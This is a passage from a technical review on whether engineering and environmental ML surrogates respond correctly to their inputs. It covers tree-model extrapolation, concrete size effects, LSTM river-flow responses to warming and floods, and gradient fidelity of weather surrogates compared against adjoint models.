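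The bundles also show how often a model in use must extrapolate. Two-thirds of the bundle cases were within the range of the tube data on every input taken separately, but only 48.7% were inside the region covered by the combinations of inputs in the tube data. Adding heated length as an input cut this to 35.6%. The main cause was diameter, because engineers use an equivalent diameter for a bundle, calculated from the shape of the channel, and in about 33% of cases this was larger than the widest tube in the training data.

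### Why tree models are flat outside their data

The response to diameter beyond 16 mm therefore matters in practice, and the predictions of standard tree-based models stop changing with diameter there. A regression tree sorts cases into groups by comparing their inputs with thresholds, such as "diameter above 14 mm". In its standard form, it then predicts one fixed number for each group, usually the average of the training cases in it. Training places every threshold within the range of the training data, so a 17 mm tube and a 37 mm tube with the same other inputs always get the same prediction. Random forests average many such trees and boosted models add them up, so their sweeps are also exactly flat past the last threshold.

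Le Corre and colleagues found that tree-based models seemed to extrapolate better than neural networks, whose accuracy fell more for wide tubes. The trees' flat response may explain this. If the table's square-root rule held up to 25 mm, the critical heat flux would fall by 20% between 16 and 25 mm. A prediction that stayed at its 16 mm value would then be 25% too high, a moderate error. A neural network tends to continue the slope it has at the edge of its data. In the slice above, the reference network's prediction drops by 45 kW/m² between 15 and 16 mm. A straight line with that slope would reach zero before 26 mm.

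The better score thus arises because a flat prediction stays fairly close to an output that changes slowly. It is not evidence that the trees have learned the effect of diameter, since they predict no change beyond the last threshold. An engineer using such a model to compare a 17 mm channel with a 25 mm one would see no difference. If the true limit falls with diameter, the model will also tend to overestimate it for the wider channel, which is dangerous.

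Within the range of the training data, a tree's curve is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one. Averaging many trees makes the jumps smaller, but their gradient is still zero almost everywhere, so a finite step, as in a sweep, is a better way to measure a tree model's sensitivity than the gradient.

### Member size and shear strength

Structural engineers face a similar extrapolation problem because laboratory specimens are usually smaller than real beams and slabs. Large concrete members fail in shear at a lower stress than small ones. According to *Critique of Critical Shear Crack Theory (CSCT) for fib Model Code Articles* (2018), this also holds for punching, in which a column breaks through the slab it supports. A theory based on the energy that a growing crack releases predicts that the strength per unit area of very large members falls in proportion to size^−0.5.

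A sweep of member depth can check that exponent. It can also reveal a tree model's failure to extrapolate, because the tree's predictions would stay constant beyond the deepest specimen in its training data. For a member four times as deep as that specimen, the theory gives about half the strength per unit area, if both are large enough for the limiting exponent to apply, so the tree would predict about twice the correct value.

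The expected response is disputed, however. The *Critique* objects to a rival theory, adopted in an international model code for concrete, which gives an exponent of −0.4 for punching in large slabs. Doubling the depth lowers the strength per unit area by 29% with an exponent of −0.5 and by 24% with −0.4. A sweep can reject a surrogate that predicts no fall in strength, but agreement with −0.5 or −0.4 would not show which theory is right.

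Structural papers also use the term "parametric study" for a different check. *Comparative Analysis of Shear Strength Prediction Models for Reinforced Concrete Slab-Column Connections* (2023) compares neural networks with design methods for punching shear. Its parametric study plots the ratio of measured to predicted strength against slab depth and other inputs. The plot shows where a model's errors are largest, but it covers only the combinations of inputs that laboratories tested.

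In the two-input example, the model ŷ = 3·x1 − x2 is off by only e, which is small and almost unrelated to either input. A plot of its errors against x2 would therefore look flat, but a sweep of x2 exposes the false slope.

### Concrete strength and wall drift

Abrams' law, which relates concrete strength to the water-cement ratio, gives a sweep a numerical target. *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* writes it as

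strength = A / B^(w/c)

where w/c is the ratio by weight. For strength at 28 days, typical constants are A = 96.55 MPa and B = 8.2. Raising the ratio from 0.4 to 0.6 should then lower the strength from about 42 to 27 MPa, a fall of roughly a third. The constants vary with the materials, so a surrogate need not match these figures exactly. A curve that rises over this range, or barely falls, would be a clear warning. At very low ratios the law itself fails, because there is too little water to react with all the cement.

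The standard dataset of 1,030 mixes makes this sweep awkward because it lists each ingredient in kilograms per cubic metre of concrete. Adding 40 kg of water with everything else fixed gives about 1.04 cubic metres of material. To keep the volume at one cubic metre, the engineer has to remove about 106 kg of aggregate. The sweep then changes two inputs, so its result includes any effect that the model assigns to the aggregate.

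The clearest structural example of a doubtful trend comes from the 164 wall tests described earlier, where two types of model disagreed about how transverse reinforcement at the wall's edges affects the drift the wall can sustain. Codes require this reinforcement because it confines the concrete and lets the wall deform further before it crushes, so adding more should increase that drift, or at least not reduce it. The support vector machine followed this trend, so the random forest's curve, which falls as reinforcement increases, is the suspect one.

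Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues also showed how a missing input can encourage this kind of fault. An earlier design equation relates drift mainly to the wall's slenderness and the shear stress it carries. The team compared models given only these two inputs with models given all the available inputs except one of the two.

| Model | Inputs | Training R² | Test R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | slenderness and shear stress | 0.78 | 0.68 |
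| Random forest | all except shear stress | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Support vector machine | slenderness and shear stress | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Support vector machine | all except slenderness | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The extra inputs improved the fit to the training data but worsened predictions for new walls. The models had used them to make up for the missing cause. An analysis of which inputs such a model relies on would then highlight details that probably have little to do with drift. The small test set makes the exact scores uncertain, but both types of model show the same pattern. The evidence about trends came from SHAP values, not sweeps. Sweeping the reinforcement ratio, starting from several real walls, would test the random forest's falling curve more directly.

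### Soil liquefaction, and how often anyone checks

In an earthquake, loose, waterlogged sand can lose its strength and behave like a liquid. Engineers know that stronger shaking makes this liquefaction more likely and denser soil makes it less likely. Researchers have published many machine-learning models of liquefaction, and a sweep can check whether they reproduce these two main effects.

In *Why "AI" Models for Predicting Soil Liquefaction have been Ignored*, Maurer and Sanger (2025) reviewed 75 publications on these models to find out why practising engineers rarely use them. Many papers did not compare their model with existing methods, and many departed from good practice in model development. Some used machine learning where it might not be useful, or made the model sound more complicated than it was. Papers often described a model without providing it.

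Missing models matter most for sweeps, because a reader can judge a held-out score from the paper alone, but nobody outside the original team can run a sweep without the model. If the paper also omits the response curves, a wrong trend would stay hidden. Sanger and Maurer later worked with a third colleague on *Mechanics-informed machine learning for geospatial modeling of soil liquefaction* (2025), which trains surrogates to mimic geotechnical models, partly to get more sensible responses to soil and shaking.

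There appears to be no survey of how often published surrogates are tested with sweeps, in liquefaction or in engineering more widely. The NEA's benchmark is unusual because its organisers required every team to submit slices in the same format. They could not have compared the 48 sets of curves otherwise.

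## Do river-flow models respond correctly to warming and rain?

Hydrologists have published several tests of how their networks respond to changes in rain and temperature, because these models may have to predict flow in a climate that nobody has measured. The networks generally predict more flow when rain increases, although their predictions level off well below the largest floods. Their response to warming is less reliable. Some predict too large a drop in flow, and others predict a rise when flow should fall.

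### Predicting flow from weather

A rainfall–runoff model takes the daily weather over a catchment and predicts the river's flow at the gauge. Hydrologists usually divide the flow by the catchment's area and give it in millimetres per day, the same unit as rain. Over many years the water stored in a catchment changes little, so most of the water that does not evaporate leaves by the river:

flow ≈ precipitation − evapotranspiration

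Evapotranspiration is the water that evaporates from the ground or passes into the air through plants. If a catchment receives 1,000 mm of precipitation a year and loses 600 mm to evapotranspiration, the river carries 400 mm. The runoff ratio, the share of precipitation that becomes flow, is then 0.4.

Most networks for this task are LSTMs. An LSTM updates a set of memory cells with each day's weather, using learned gates that control how much new information enters the cells, how much old information stays and how much reaches the output. After typically 365 days of weather, it calculates the last day's flow as a weighted sum of the cells' outputs. One LSTM often covers hundreds of catchments, in which case it also receives fixed attributes of each, such as elevation, soil type and average temperature.

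Tests on held-out years and rivers measure accuracy only in climates that have already occurred. There are no flow records from a catchment that is 4 °C warmer than today and receives the same rain. Process-based models are an imperfect substitute for such records, because models that fit the past equally well can give very different projections. Wi and Steinschneider (2024) point this out in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, and therefore test responses that theory can predict at least roughly. If the air warms and precipitation stays the same, more water should evaporate, so annual flow and the runoff ratio should fall. Catchments with glaciers are an exception, because melting ice adds water until the ice runs out.

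### Does warming reduce flow?

In 2022, Wi and Steinschneider tested this on 15 catchments that drain into California's Central Valley. They trained one LSTM on all 15 and calibrated three process-based models, SAC-SMA, Hymod and VIC, for comparison. They scored the models by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is R² calculated from a river's daily flows. Over ten held-out years, the LSTM averaged 0.86 and the best process-based model, SAC-SMA, averaged 0.79.

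They then added 1 to 4 °C to every day's temperature and left precipitation unchanged. All four models shifted flow from summer to winter, as expected when more precipitation falls as rain and snow melts earlier. The runoff ratio fell in all 15 catchments in every process-based model, but in the LSTM it rose in six. For the Feather River, annual flow fell by 16 to 26 mm per degree of warming in the process-based models and rose slightly in the LSTM.

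One argument for the LSTM's answer is that warming shifts runoff into winter, when little water evaporates, which could save some of the water that summer heat would otherwise remove. The researchers thought this unlikely because several studies of measured flows link warming in the United States to lower runoff ratios.

An ordinary extrapolation test did not reveal the problem. When the researchers trained the LSTM on the 15 coldest years of the record and tested it on the 10 warmest, its average NSE was still 0.79. The two sets of years presumably differ by much less than 4 °C, and each year's flow depends heavily on its rain and snow, so a small error in the temperature response would barely affect the score.

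### Adding a process-based model's output

The researchers also tried to transfer the process-based models' treatment of evaporation by training one version of the LSTM to predict a process-based model's evapotranspiration as well as the river's flow. It reproduced the evapotranspiration almost perfectly, with an NSE of 0.98 for SAC-SMA's values, and correctly predicted more of it under warming. Yet the number of catchments with a rising runoff ratio hardly changed, and that number rose considerably when soil moisture became a third target. The network doesn't have to conserve water, so it can predict more evaporation and more flow from the same rain.

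Another version of the LSTM took evapotranspiration estimates from a process-based model as an extra input. With estimates from SAC-SMA, the runoff ratio fell under warming in all 15 catchments. With estimates from Hymod or VIC, the ratio rose in more catchments than it did with the plain LSTM. SAC-SMA's seasonal pattern of evapotranspiration was the closest of the three to a satellite-based estimate, which may be why it worked. All the versions predicted past flow about equally well, so comparing their accuracy on past flow could not have revealed this difference.

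A larger training set helped more dependably. An LSTM that other researchers had trained on 531 catchments across the United States predicted a rising runoff ratio in only 27 of them, about 5%. All 27 are in the west, and 17 have some permanent snow or ice, so some of the increases may be right. But a few are in places such as southern California and Arizona, where snow matters little or not at all and the researchers could think of no mechanism for an increase.

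### How much flow should warming remove?

A network can correctly predict that warming reduces river flow and still greatly overestimate the reduction. The 2024 study tests the size of the predicted reduction in 212 catchments around the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River.

The test depends on two formulas for potential evapotranspiration (PET), or evaporative demand. Hamon's formula uses only temperature and day length. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the net radiation at the surface, which supplies the energy for evaporation, and uses temperature mainly to determine how much of that energy evaporates water. The two give similar values in today's climate because warm days tend to be sunny, but warming raises Hamon's estimate more. Between 10 and 14 °C, Hamon's estimate rises by about 28%, whereas the direct effect of temperature raises the Priestley–Taylor estimate by about 10%. Across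 the Great Lakes catchments, Hamon's estimate was about 16% higher on average after 4 °C of warming. Hydrologists generally regard the energy-based estimates as more realistic for a changed climate.

Wi and Steinschneider trained each model twice, once with each PET estimate as an input. They then ran each version on the historical weather with 4 °C added and PET recalculated by the formula used in its training. A model in which PET controls the water loss should lose much less flow with the Priestley–Taylor estimate, because that estimate rises less with warming. A model that uses temperature instead should lose about the same flow with either estimate, because the warming is the same.

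The process-based models (HBV, SAC-SMA and Hymod) behaved as expected. They predicted a median loss of flow of 17–25% with Hamon's estimate and only 6–9% with Priestley–Taylor. The LSTM predicted a 20% loss with Priestley–Taylor, and the distribution of its losses across catchments was almost the same with Hamon's estimate.

The LSTM had relied on temperature as a stand-in for evaporative demand. Daily temperature in these catchments has an average correlation of 0.94 with Hamon's PET estimate and 0.83 with Priestley–Taylor's, so either input could explain past losses. In terms of the two-input example, PET is x1, the real cause, and temperature is x2, which contributes little beyond PET.

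In a rough water balance for the catchment with 400 mm of flow and 600 mm of evapotranspiration, losing 20% of the flow means evaporating another 80 mm, a rise of 13%. The researchers calculated that 4 °C of warming with unchanged sunshine raises Priestley–Taylor PET by 9–14% in catchments across the United States. A 20% loss would therefore require evapotranspiration to rise about as much as PET all year, even when the soil is too dry to supply the water. A 6–9% loss of flow would require evapotranspiration to rise by only 4–6%.

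The networks were more accurate on past flows, however. In 71 catchments not used to train them, each of the three networks in the study had a median KGE above 0.71. The process-based models, which had to use parameters from a nearby catchment, had medians of 0.54–0.58.

The test is less informative about other features of the flow. The process-based models disagreed about whether low flows would rise or fall, so they could not serve as a reference for low flows. They also moved the season's flow earlier by about a week more than the networks did, and it is unclear which is right. The warming scenario is artificial because sunshine and humidity stay at their historical values while the temperature rises. Some of the LSTM's error may come from this unfamiliar combination of inputs.

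### Warm places and warmer climates

One explanation for the excessive loss is that the LSTM was trained only on the climates around the Great Lakes. Wi and Steinschneider tested this with the national LSTM from their California work, whose training catchments extend as far south as about 26° north and include much warmer places. Its inputs include temperature, radiation and vapour pressure, which together largely determine PET, but not PET itself.

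In 29 catchments within the Great Lakes basin, the national LSTM predicted a median loss of river flow of about 25% under 4 °C of warming. This was 16 to 19 percentage points more than the process-based models predicted with Priestley–Taylor potential evapotranspiration.

To find out why, the researchers compared pairs of US catchments whose average precipitation differed by no more than 1%. When one catchment was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less flow, close to the loss the network predicted. Its PET was also about 20% higher, partly because it received about 9% more solar radiation. Warming a single catchment by 4 °C does not add solar radiation, so its PET rises by only 9–14%.

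The network had apparently learned how warm places differ from cool ones and applied that difference to a warming climate. Adding more catchments would correct this only if some were warm without being sunny. Day-to-day variation doesn't separate temperature from solar radiation either, because the median correlation between their daily values within a catchment is 0.85.

### Networks that conserve water

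The mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM), unlike a standard LSTM, has to account for all the rain it receives. It divides precipitation among its memory cells and tracks that water from day to day. One cell collects the water that never reaches the river, and everything the other cells release becomes flow.

This network lost nearly as much water with one PET estimate as with the other, so conserving water was not enough. Conservation fixes the total, but the network can still send any amount to the loss cell, and that amount can depend on temperature.

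Wi and Steinschneider therefore added a limit. In their version, the MC-LSTM-PET, the daily loss cannot exceed PET, and any excess goes back to the river:

flow = water released by the other cells + max(0, water in the loss cell − PET)

If the loss cell receives 5 mm on a day when PET is 3 mm, 3 mm leaves the catchment and 2 mm joins the flow. This network's predicted flow fell considerably less with Priestley–Taylor PET than with Hamon's, and it followed the process-based models closely in both cases. It predicted past flows about as accurately as the other networks. A later section covers whether conserving mass reduces accuracy in general.

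Another test compared the water in the loss cell with satellite-based estimates of evapotranspiration, which were not used to train any of the models. The MC-LSTM had a median KGE of 0.53–0.57. The MC-LSTM-PET did about as well as SAC-SMA and HBV, which had medians of about 0.8. But the satellite product also uses Priestley–Taylor PET, so some of this agreement comes from the shared formula.

The limit also assumes that, apart from river flow, water leaves a catchment only through evapotranspiration. Where people divert water, or where groundwater flows out beneath the catchment, the network would add the missing water to its predicted river flow. The assumption is reasonable around the Great Lakes but would be much less so in dry regions.

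### Changing rain and temperature separately

Metamorphic tests, which check how a model's output changes when its inputs change and need no measured answer, can also cover rain. Yang and Chui (2021), in *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing*, applied them to several machine-learning models that predict the size of floods in Germany. One test was whether predicted runoff rises when rainfall rises. They found no correlation between a model's accuracy and how consistently its predictions changed as expected, so choosing the most accurate model would not have helped to find a consistent one.

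Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, extended the method by giving several models the same test. They compared an LSTM trained on 671 US catchments with two process-based models, HBV and GR4neige, a French model with a snow component. In separate tests for each catchment, they increased precipitation by 10% on every wet day and raised every day's temperature by 1 °C.

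A poor fit could explain a wrong response, so they kept only catchments where every model had an NSE above 0.8 in the calibration period. They chose 12, of which four were low and warm, four were at intermediate altitude, and four were very high and cold. Extra rain should increase the flow in all 12. Warming should reduce the flow in the warm catchments, especially in summer. In the cold ones, it should raise the flow early in the melt season and reduce it later, when the snow has gone.

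They distinguish four outcomes:

- **a:** All models respond as expected and agree with one another, which increases trust in all of them.
- **b:** All models respond in the expected direction, but by different amounts. The test cannot show which amount is right.
- **c:** Some models respond as expected and others do not, so at least some of them need work.
- **d:** The models agree with one another but contradict the expectation. Either they share a fault or the experts are wrong.

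Three of the four outcomes occurred:

| Catchments | 10% more precipitation | 1 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Low and warm | a | c |
| Intermediate altitude | b | b |
| Very high and cold | b | b |

In the catchments marked b, the LSTM's responses were generally smaller and smoother than those of the process-based models. The LSTM failed only in its response to warming in warm catchments, where it often predicted more flow, particularly during floods, although the rain had not changed. The process-based models predicted less flow there, apart from brief increases when a flood peak shifted slightly in time.

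### Which catchments the network trained on

Reichert and colleagues then retrained the LSTM to look for the cause. Leaving out attributes that could stand in for temperature, such as mean elevation, did not fix the problem, but restricting the training set to lower-lying catchments did. They used successively smaller sets of 515, 361 and 211 catchments, with five random seeds for each.

Models trained on 515 catchments still mostly predicted more flow in the test catchments under warming. Models trained on 211 catchments, all with an average elevation below 300 m, mostly predicted less, as expected. Every version fitted past flows very well, and the response to extra rain was nearly the same in all of them.

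This is a fault whichever sign is correct, because the same change cannot both raise and lower a river's flow. Twelve hand-picked catchments can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a model can have it despite fitting the catchment of interest well. The response to rain can also have the wrong sign, as it did for the LSTM in *HydroTuring*, described earlier.

The standard advice is to train Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks on as many catchments as possible. In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained separately on each of 531 US catchments with networks trained on all 531 together. The joint networks were more accurate overall, and the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) kept rising as the number of catchments per network increased to 531. Process-based models, by contrast,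 do best when hydrologists calibrate them to one catchment at a time. Yet 122 of the 150 recent LSTM papers that the group surveyed used networks trained on individual catchments.

Their main explanation is that a diverse training set exposes the network to a wider range of conditions. A wetter or warmer future in one catchment may resemble the present in another, so the network is less likely to have to extrapolate.

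The two studies conflict less than they appear to, and neither supports training on one river. Kratzert and colleagues measure accuracy on past flows. In Reichert and colleagues' study, adding high catchments did not reduce that accuracy either, and changed only the response to warming. Even the smallest of their three sets had 211 catchments, and when they reduced it further, both the fit and the predictions got worse.

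Researchers disagree about whether dissimilar catchments are worth adding, and the accuracy results don't settle the question. Kratzert and colleagues found that networks trained on groups of similar catchments did better than networks trained on random groups of the same size, but not as well as one trained on all the catchments. That network was not the best in every catchment, though, and they found no reliable way to predict where one trained on fewer catchments would do better. With a much larger dataset, training on a large group of similar catchments might work better than training on the full set.

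The argument for diversity also assumes that a network can use a catchment's attributes to work out which other catchments are similar. Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025), in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, tested this by training LSTMs with and without attributes such as soil type and elevation. The attributes clearly improved predictions for catchments in the training set, but most of the advantage disappeared for catchments outside it. The networks seem to have used the attributes largely to identify each catchment, and to have learned little about how soil or elevation affects flow.

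This may be why changing the attributes can produce badly wrong predictions. When Wi and Steinschneider raised the average temperature and dryness attributes of each Great Lakes catchment to match the warmer weather, their three regional networks predicted more flow in 15–40% of catchments, depending on the network and the PET estimate. The national LSTM stayed stable under the same change, which is some evidence in favour of large and varied training sets.

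### The effect of a few warm days

Adding a constant to every day's temperature tests a model's response to a changed climate, but a forecaster may care more about its response to a warm week. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, examined short-term responses in 672 North American catchments where an LSTM predicted flow well. They calculated impulse responses, which show how an isolated pulse in precipitation, temperature or PET changes the simulated flow over the following days. They use "functional realism" to mean how closely these internal responses match defensible mechanisms of streamflow generation.

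In over 70% of the catchments where rain dominates the flow, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow, even without rain. It also made the simulated river respond faster. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, the journal paper on the same work, gives the example of a dry heatwave raising the predicted flow.

In snow-dominated catchments, the LSTM often treated PET as a driver of snowmelt. Temperature explains melting better, and PET rises with it. The reverse happened in the Great Lakes case, where temperature stood in for PET. Which input replaces the other seems to vary with the catchment and the training set, as expected if the data cannot separate them.

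Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes. Temperature and flow both follow the seasons, and one network has to fit snow-fed and rain-fed rivers together. Snowmelt raises flow on warm days in snow-fed rivers, and a network could carry that link over to rain-fed ones. That would also explain why the LSTM from Reichert's group responded correctly in warm, low catchments only when it was trained without the high ones.

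The positive response to warm days need not contradict the excessive water losses around the Great Lakes. An LSTM is nonlinear and its output depends on a year of weather, so a short warm spell and a permanent warming of 4 °C can have opposite effects in the same network. A check at one time scale therefore gives little assurance about another.

Judging these responses still requires someone to say which mechanisms are defensible. *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2026) proposes using measurements as the reference instead. The method extracts impulse responses to rain from the measured flow and from the LSTM's simulated flow, then compares them. This avoids relying on expert opinion or another model, but it covers only conditions that occurred during the record.

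### The largest floods

A test with 10% more rain shows whether predicted flow rises, but not what happens when the rain is far outside the usual range. The LSTM's structure limits how high its predictions can go. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the cells' outputs, each between −1 and 1, so it cannot exceed the sum of the weights' absolute values plus a small constant. With three cells and weights of 10, −4 and 6, the highest possible flow would be about 20 mm a day.

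Training on more varied data raises the highest flow a network can predict. Kratzert and colleagues counted the flows in their test period that each network could not have predicted under any weather. There were 10 for the network trained on all 531 catchments and more than 6,000 in total for the networks trained on single catchments.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, found that LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments could not predict flows above 73 mm a day. The training data contained 66 days with higher flows, up to 183 mm, so the networks could not reproduce some of the floods they had been trained on. In the experiments, their predictions never exceeded 60 mm a day, even with 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days.

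| Network | Training data | Theoretical ceiling (mm/day) | Highest flow reached (mm/day) | Highest flow in training (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells | Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells | Switzerland and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |

A larger network and more data raised both limits, but the highest flow actually reached remained well below the floods in training.

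The researchers also replaced the rain on very wet days in 25 catchments with storms of the kind engineers use to design flood defences, which are expected about once in 50, 100 or 300 years. For the event with the most runoff in each catchment, rain increased by 43% between the 50-year and the 300-year storm, while the flow predicted by the LSTM increased by 25%. In the three events with the most runoff overall, rain increased by 39% and predicted flow by 6%.

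The network therefore predicts that a smaller share of the rain reaches the river in larger storms. Hydrologists expect the opposite, because larger storms saturate more of the ground, which then stops absorbing water. The network would still pass a check of the sign alone, since its predicted flow does rise with the rain.

The ceiling explains only part of the flattening. During one-day storms, many of the memory cells were still far from their limits because the gates had kept out most of the extra rain or discarded much of the earlier information. Baste and colleagues suggest that training also contributes, because extreme floods are so rare that fitting them barely reduces the network's overall error and may make it less accurate on ordinary days.

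The benchmark was a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of several copies of HBV, which then calculate the flow. Its median NSE on ordinary test data was slightly lower than the standalone LSTM's, at 0.79 against 0.84. Its predicted flow has no ceiling, and it increased by 48% in the events where the standalone LSTM's increased by 25%. The test storms have two weaknesses that affect both models. The rain amounts came from single weather stations, whereas the models had trained on catchment averages, and only the rain changed while the other weather stayed the same.

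The hybrid model is also an imperfect reference. Its response to heavier storms is nearly linear because HBV's stores release water roughly in proportion to their contents. If the true response steepens as the ground saturates, the hybrid model will also underestimate the most extreme floods, though by less than the LSTM.

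## Do accurate flow and weather surrogates have the right gradients?

A hydrologist can test a river-flow model by changing one of the few weather variables it takes in each day. A weather surrogate takes in the state of the whole atmosphere, which can mean more than 70 million numbers, too many to vary one by one. Its gradient gives the effect of a small change in each of them. Researchers have compared such gradients with those of physical simulators and found that a low forecast error does not reliably indicate accurate gradients. Some surrogates have roughly the right gradients, while others that forecast almost as well have gradients that are mostly wrong.

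### Running a forecast backwards

A flow surrogate usually predicts one short step ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next. To get a gradient, the tester picks a single number J that depends on the forecast, such as the average temperature of a small region after 20 steps. The gradient of J consists of the rates at which J changes with each input.

Two cells of air are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the wind blows from cell A to cell B, and let a and b be the amounts by which the cells are warmer than usual. In each step,

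a(new) = 0.6·a

b(new) = 0.4·a + 0.6·b

Let J be the value of b after two steps. Running the model forwards once for each input would give the gradient, but working backwards takes less computation because one pass gives the rates for all the inputs, however many there are. At the end, the rate of change of J is 0 with respect to a and 1 with respect to b. One step earlier, the second equation gives rates of 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b. Another step back, the rate for a is 0.6·0.4 + 0.4·0.6 = 0.48 and the rate for b is 0.6·0.6 = 0.36. The final temperature of cell B therefore depends more on the starting temperature upstream than on its own.

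In a neural network this backward pass is called backpropagation. Every deep-learning library can do it, because training uses the same pass to adjust the network's weights. For a physical simulator, the program that runs the pass is called an adjoint model. Its forward counterpart, the tangent-linear model, carries a small change in the inputs through to the outputs. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) explains that adjoint models are used mainly for sensitivity analysis, and that all their other uses derive from it. Writing an adjoint model by hand takes a lot of tedious work, according to *Atmospheric Predictability from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024), partly because the programmer has to decide how to treat processes that switch on and off.

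Both kinds of gradient are linear approximations around one state of the flow. For weather systems outside the tropics, the approximation generally holds for two to three days in models without moisture, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's *Tangent linear approximation*.

The two cells also show how an accurate surrogate can have the wrong gradient. Suppose a and b are nearly equal throughout the training data, perhaps because every weather system covers both cells. Then 0.48·a + 0.36·b is almost the same as 0.84·b, and a surrogate that predicts 0.84·b forecasts almost perfectly. But its gradient is (0, 0.84) instead of (0.48, 0.36), so the surrogate does not respond to the upstream cell.

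Two scores measure this kind of fault:

- The relative error is the length of the difference between the two gradients, divided by the length of the true one. Here it is 0.68/0.6, or about 1.13. A model that always gave the same answer would have a gradient of zero and score exactly 1.
- The cosine similarity compares only the patterns. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is 0.6.

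### Four surrogates of a heated fluid

A mismatch between a network's gradient and an adjoint's is hard to interpret if the adjoint and the training data come from different simulators. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used the same simulator for both in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*.

They simulated two-dimensional Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid between a hot lower plate and a cold upper plate forms rising and sinking plumes. The grid had 128 by 64 points, with a temperature and two velocities at each, so the state has 24,576 numbers, far too many to compute Sobol' indices with the pick-freeze scheme. They used 50 simulations for training and 20 for testing, each starting from rest with a different small temperature disturbance.

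Four networks shared the same training data, loss function, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. FNO and AFNO process the flow as a sum of waves. Swin Transformer relates points to one another within small windows that shift from layer to layer, and IFactFormer-RB relates them along one grid axis at a time. Each network's average relative forecast error stayed below about 0.12 over 100 steps.

For the gradients, J was the average temperature of a target region at step 20. The scores are averages over the 20 test simulations:

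| Surrogate | Rank by forecast error | Relative gradient error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | about 0.3 |

Swin Transformer forecast almost as well as IFactFormer-RB over these 20 steps, but its gradients were no better than those of FNO, the worst forecaster. The adjoint's gradient was a continuous band upstream of the target, along the side of a plume that later moved into the target. IFactFormer-RB reproduced this band. Swin Transformer's gradient was split into patches of mixed sign, too large near the target and small along much of the plume's path.

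Three of the four networks had a relative error above 1, so they scored worse than a model with no response to its inputs. Their cosine similarities were positive, so their gradients had some of the right pattern. Together, an error of 2 and a similarity of 0.3 imply a gradient roughly twice as large as it should be and mostly in the wrong places.

Chen and colleagues also scored the predicted Nusselt number, which measures how much heat the flow carries from plate to plate. Swin Transformer's error in this number grew until it was larger than AFNO's. Checking a physically meaningful output therefore gave a hint of trouble, but all the networks' errors on it were small and did not suggest that their gradients differed so much.

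The training objective helps explain the result because it rewards a network for predicting the next state and constrains the gradient only indirectly. The simulations also contain only states that the flow reaches by itself, much as the two cells always warmed together, so the data hold little information about the effects of other changes. Training on derivatives, which a later section covers, supplies that information directly.

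Chen and colleagues then checked whether the errors matter for changes of realistic size. They added disturbances to the starting state and ran the simulator and the surrogates from the disturbed states. The adjoint's linear estimate stayed close to the simulator's actual response except for the largest disturbances, and each surrogate's gradient predicted that surrogate's own response well. But the surrogates' responses differed from the simulator's by much more than the approximation error. IFactFormer-RB again did best, followed by AFNO, FNO and Swin Transformer. Swin Transformer would therefore give a poor estimate of how uncertainty in the starting state spreads through a forecast, even though its forecasts are accurate.

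The gap between the networks persisted with other target regions and longer lead times. Its cause is less clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that how each architecture connects distant points plays a part, but they acknowledge that the number of parameters, the course of training or the smoothness of the network's functions could too. Retraining each architecture with several seeds would show how much of the gap is due to chance. The flow is also far simpler than the atmosphere, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a matched adjoint of a full weather model.

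### El Niño, where no adjoint exists

Many systems have no adjoint to compare a surrogate's gradients with. Chen and colleagues studied one example, El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. Their network, CTEFNet, uses the past 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields to predict the Niño 3.4 index, a measure of sea temperature in one region of the equatorial Pacific, over the next 24 months. Its forecasts are skilful up to 20 months ahead. The researchers calculated the network's gradients for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and used three indirect tests to check them instead.

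One check was whether the gradients agree from event to event. They averaged the 11 gradients, kept only the locations where the average differed significantly from zero, and repeated this with a different event left out each time. The pattern remained even when the omitted event was one of the strongest, those of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16.

Another study compared the gradient with the network's response to a larger change. It altered sea temperature and wind together in three regions, following the anomalies observed in each event. The change in the predicted index closely matched the estimate from the gradient.

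Finally, they compared the pattern with what oceanographers know about El Niño. About nine months before the target period, the forecast became sensitive to warmth in the eastern Pacific and to westerly winds over the tropical Pacific. Both are part of a known feedback in which warming in the east weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water flow east. The forecast also rose with cooling in the tropical North Atlantic, which earlier studies had linked to El Niño through the winds.

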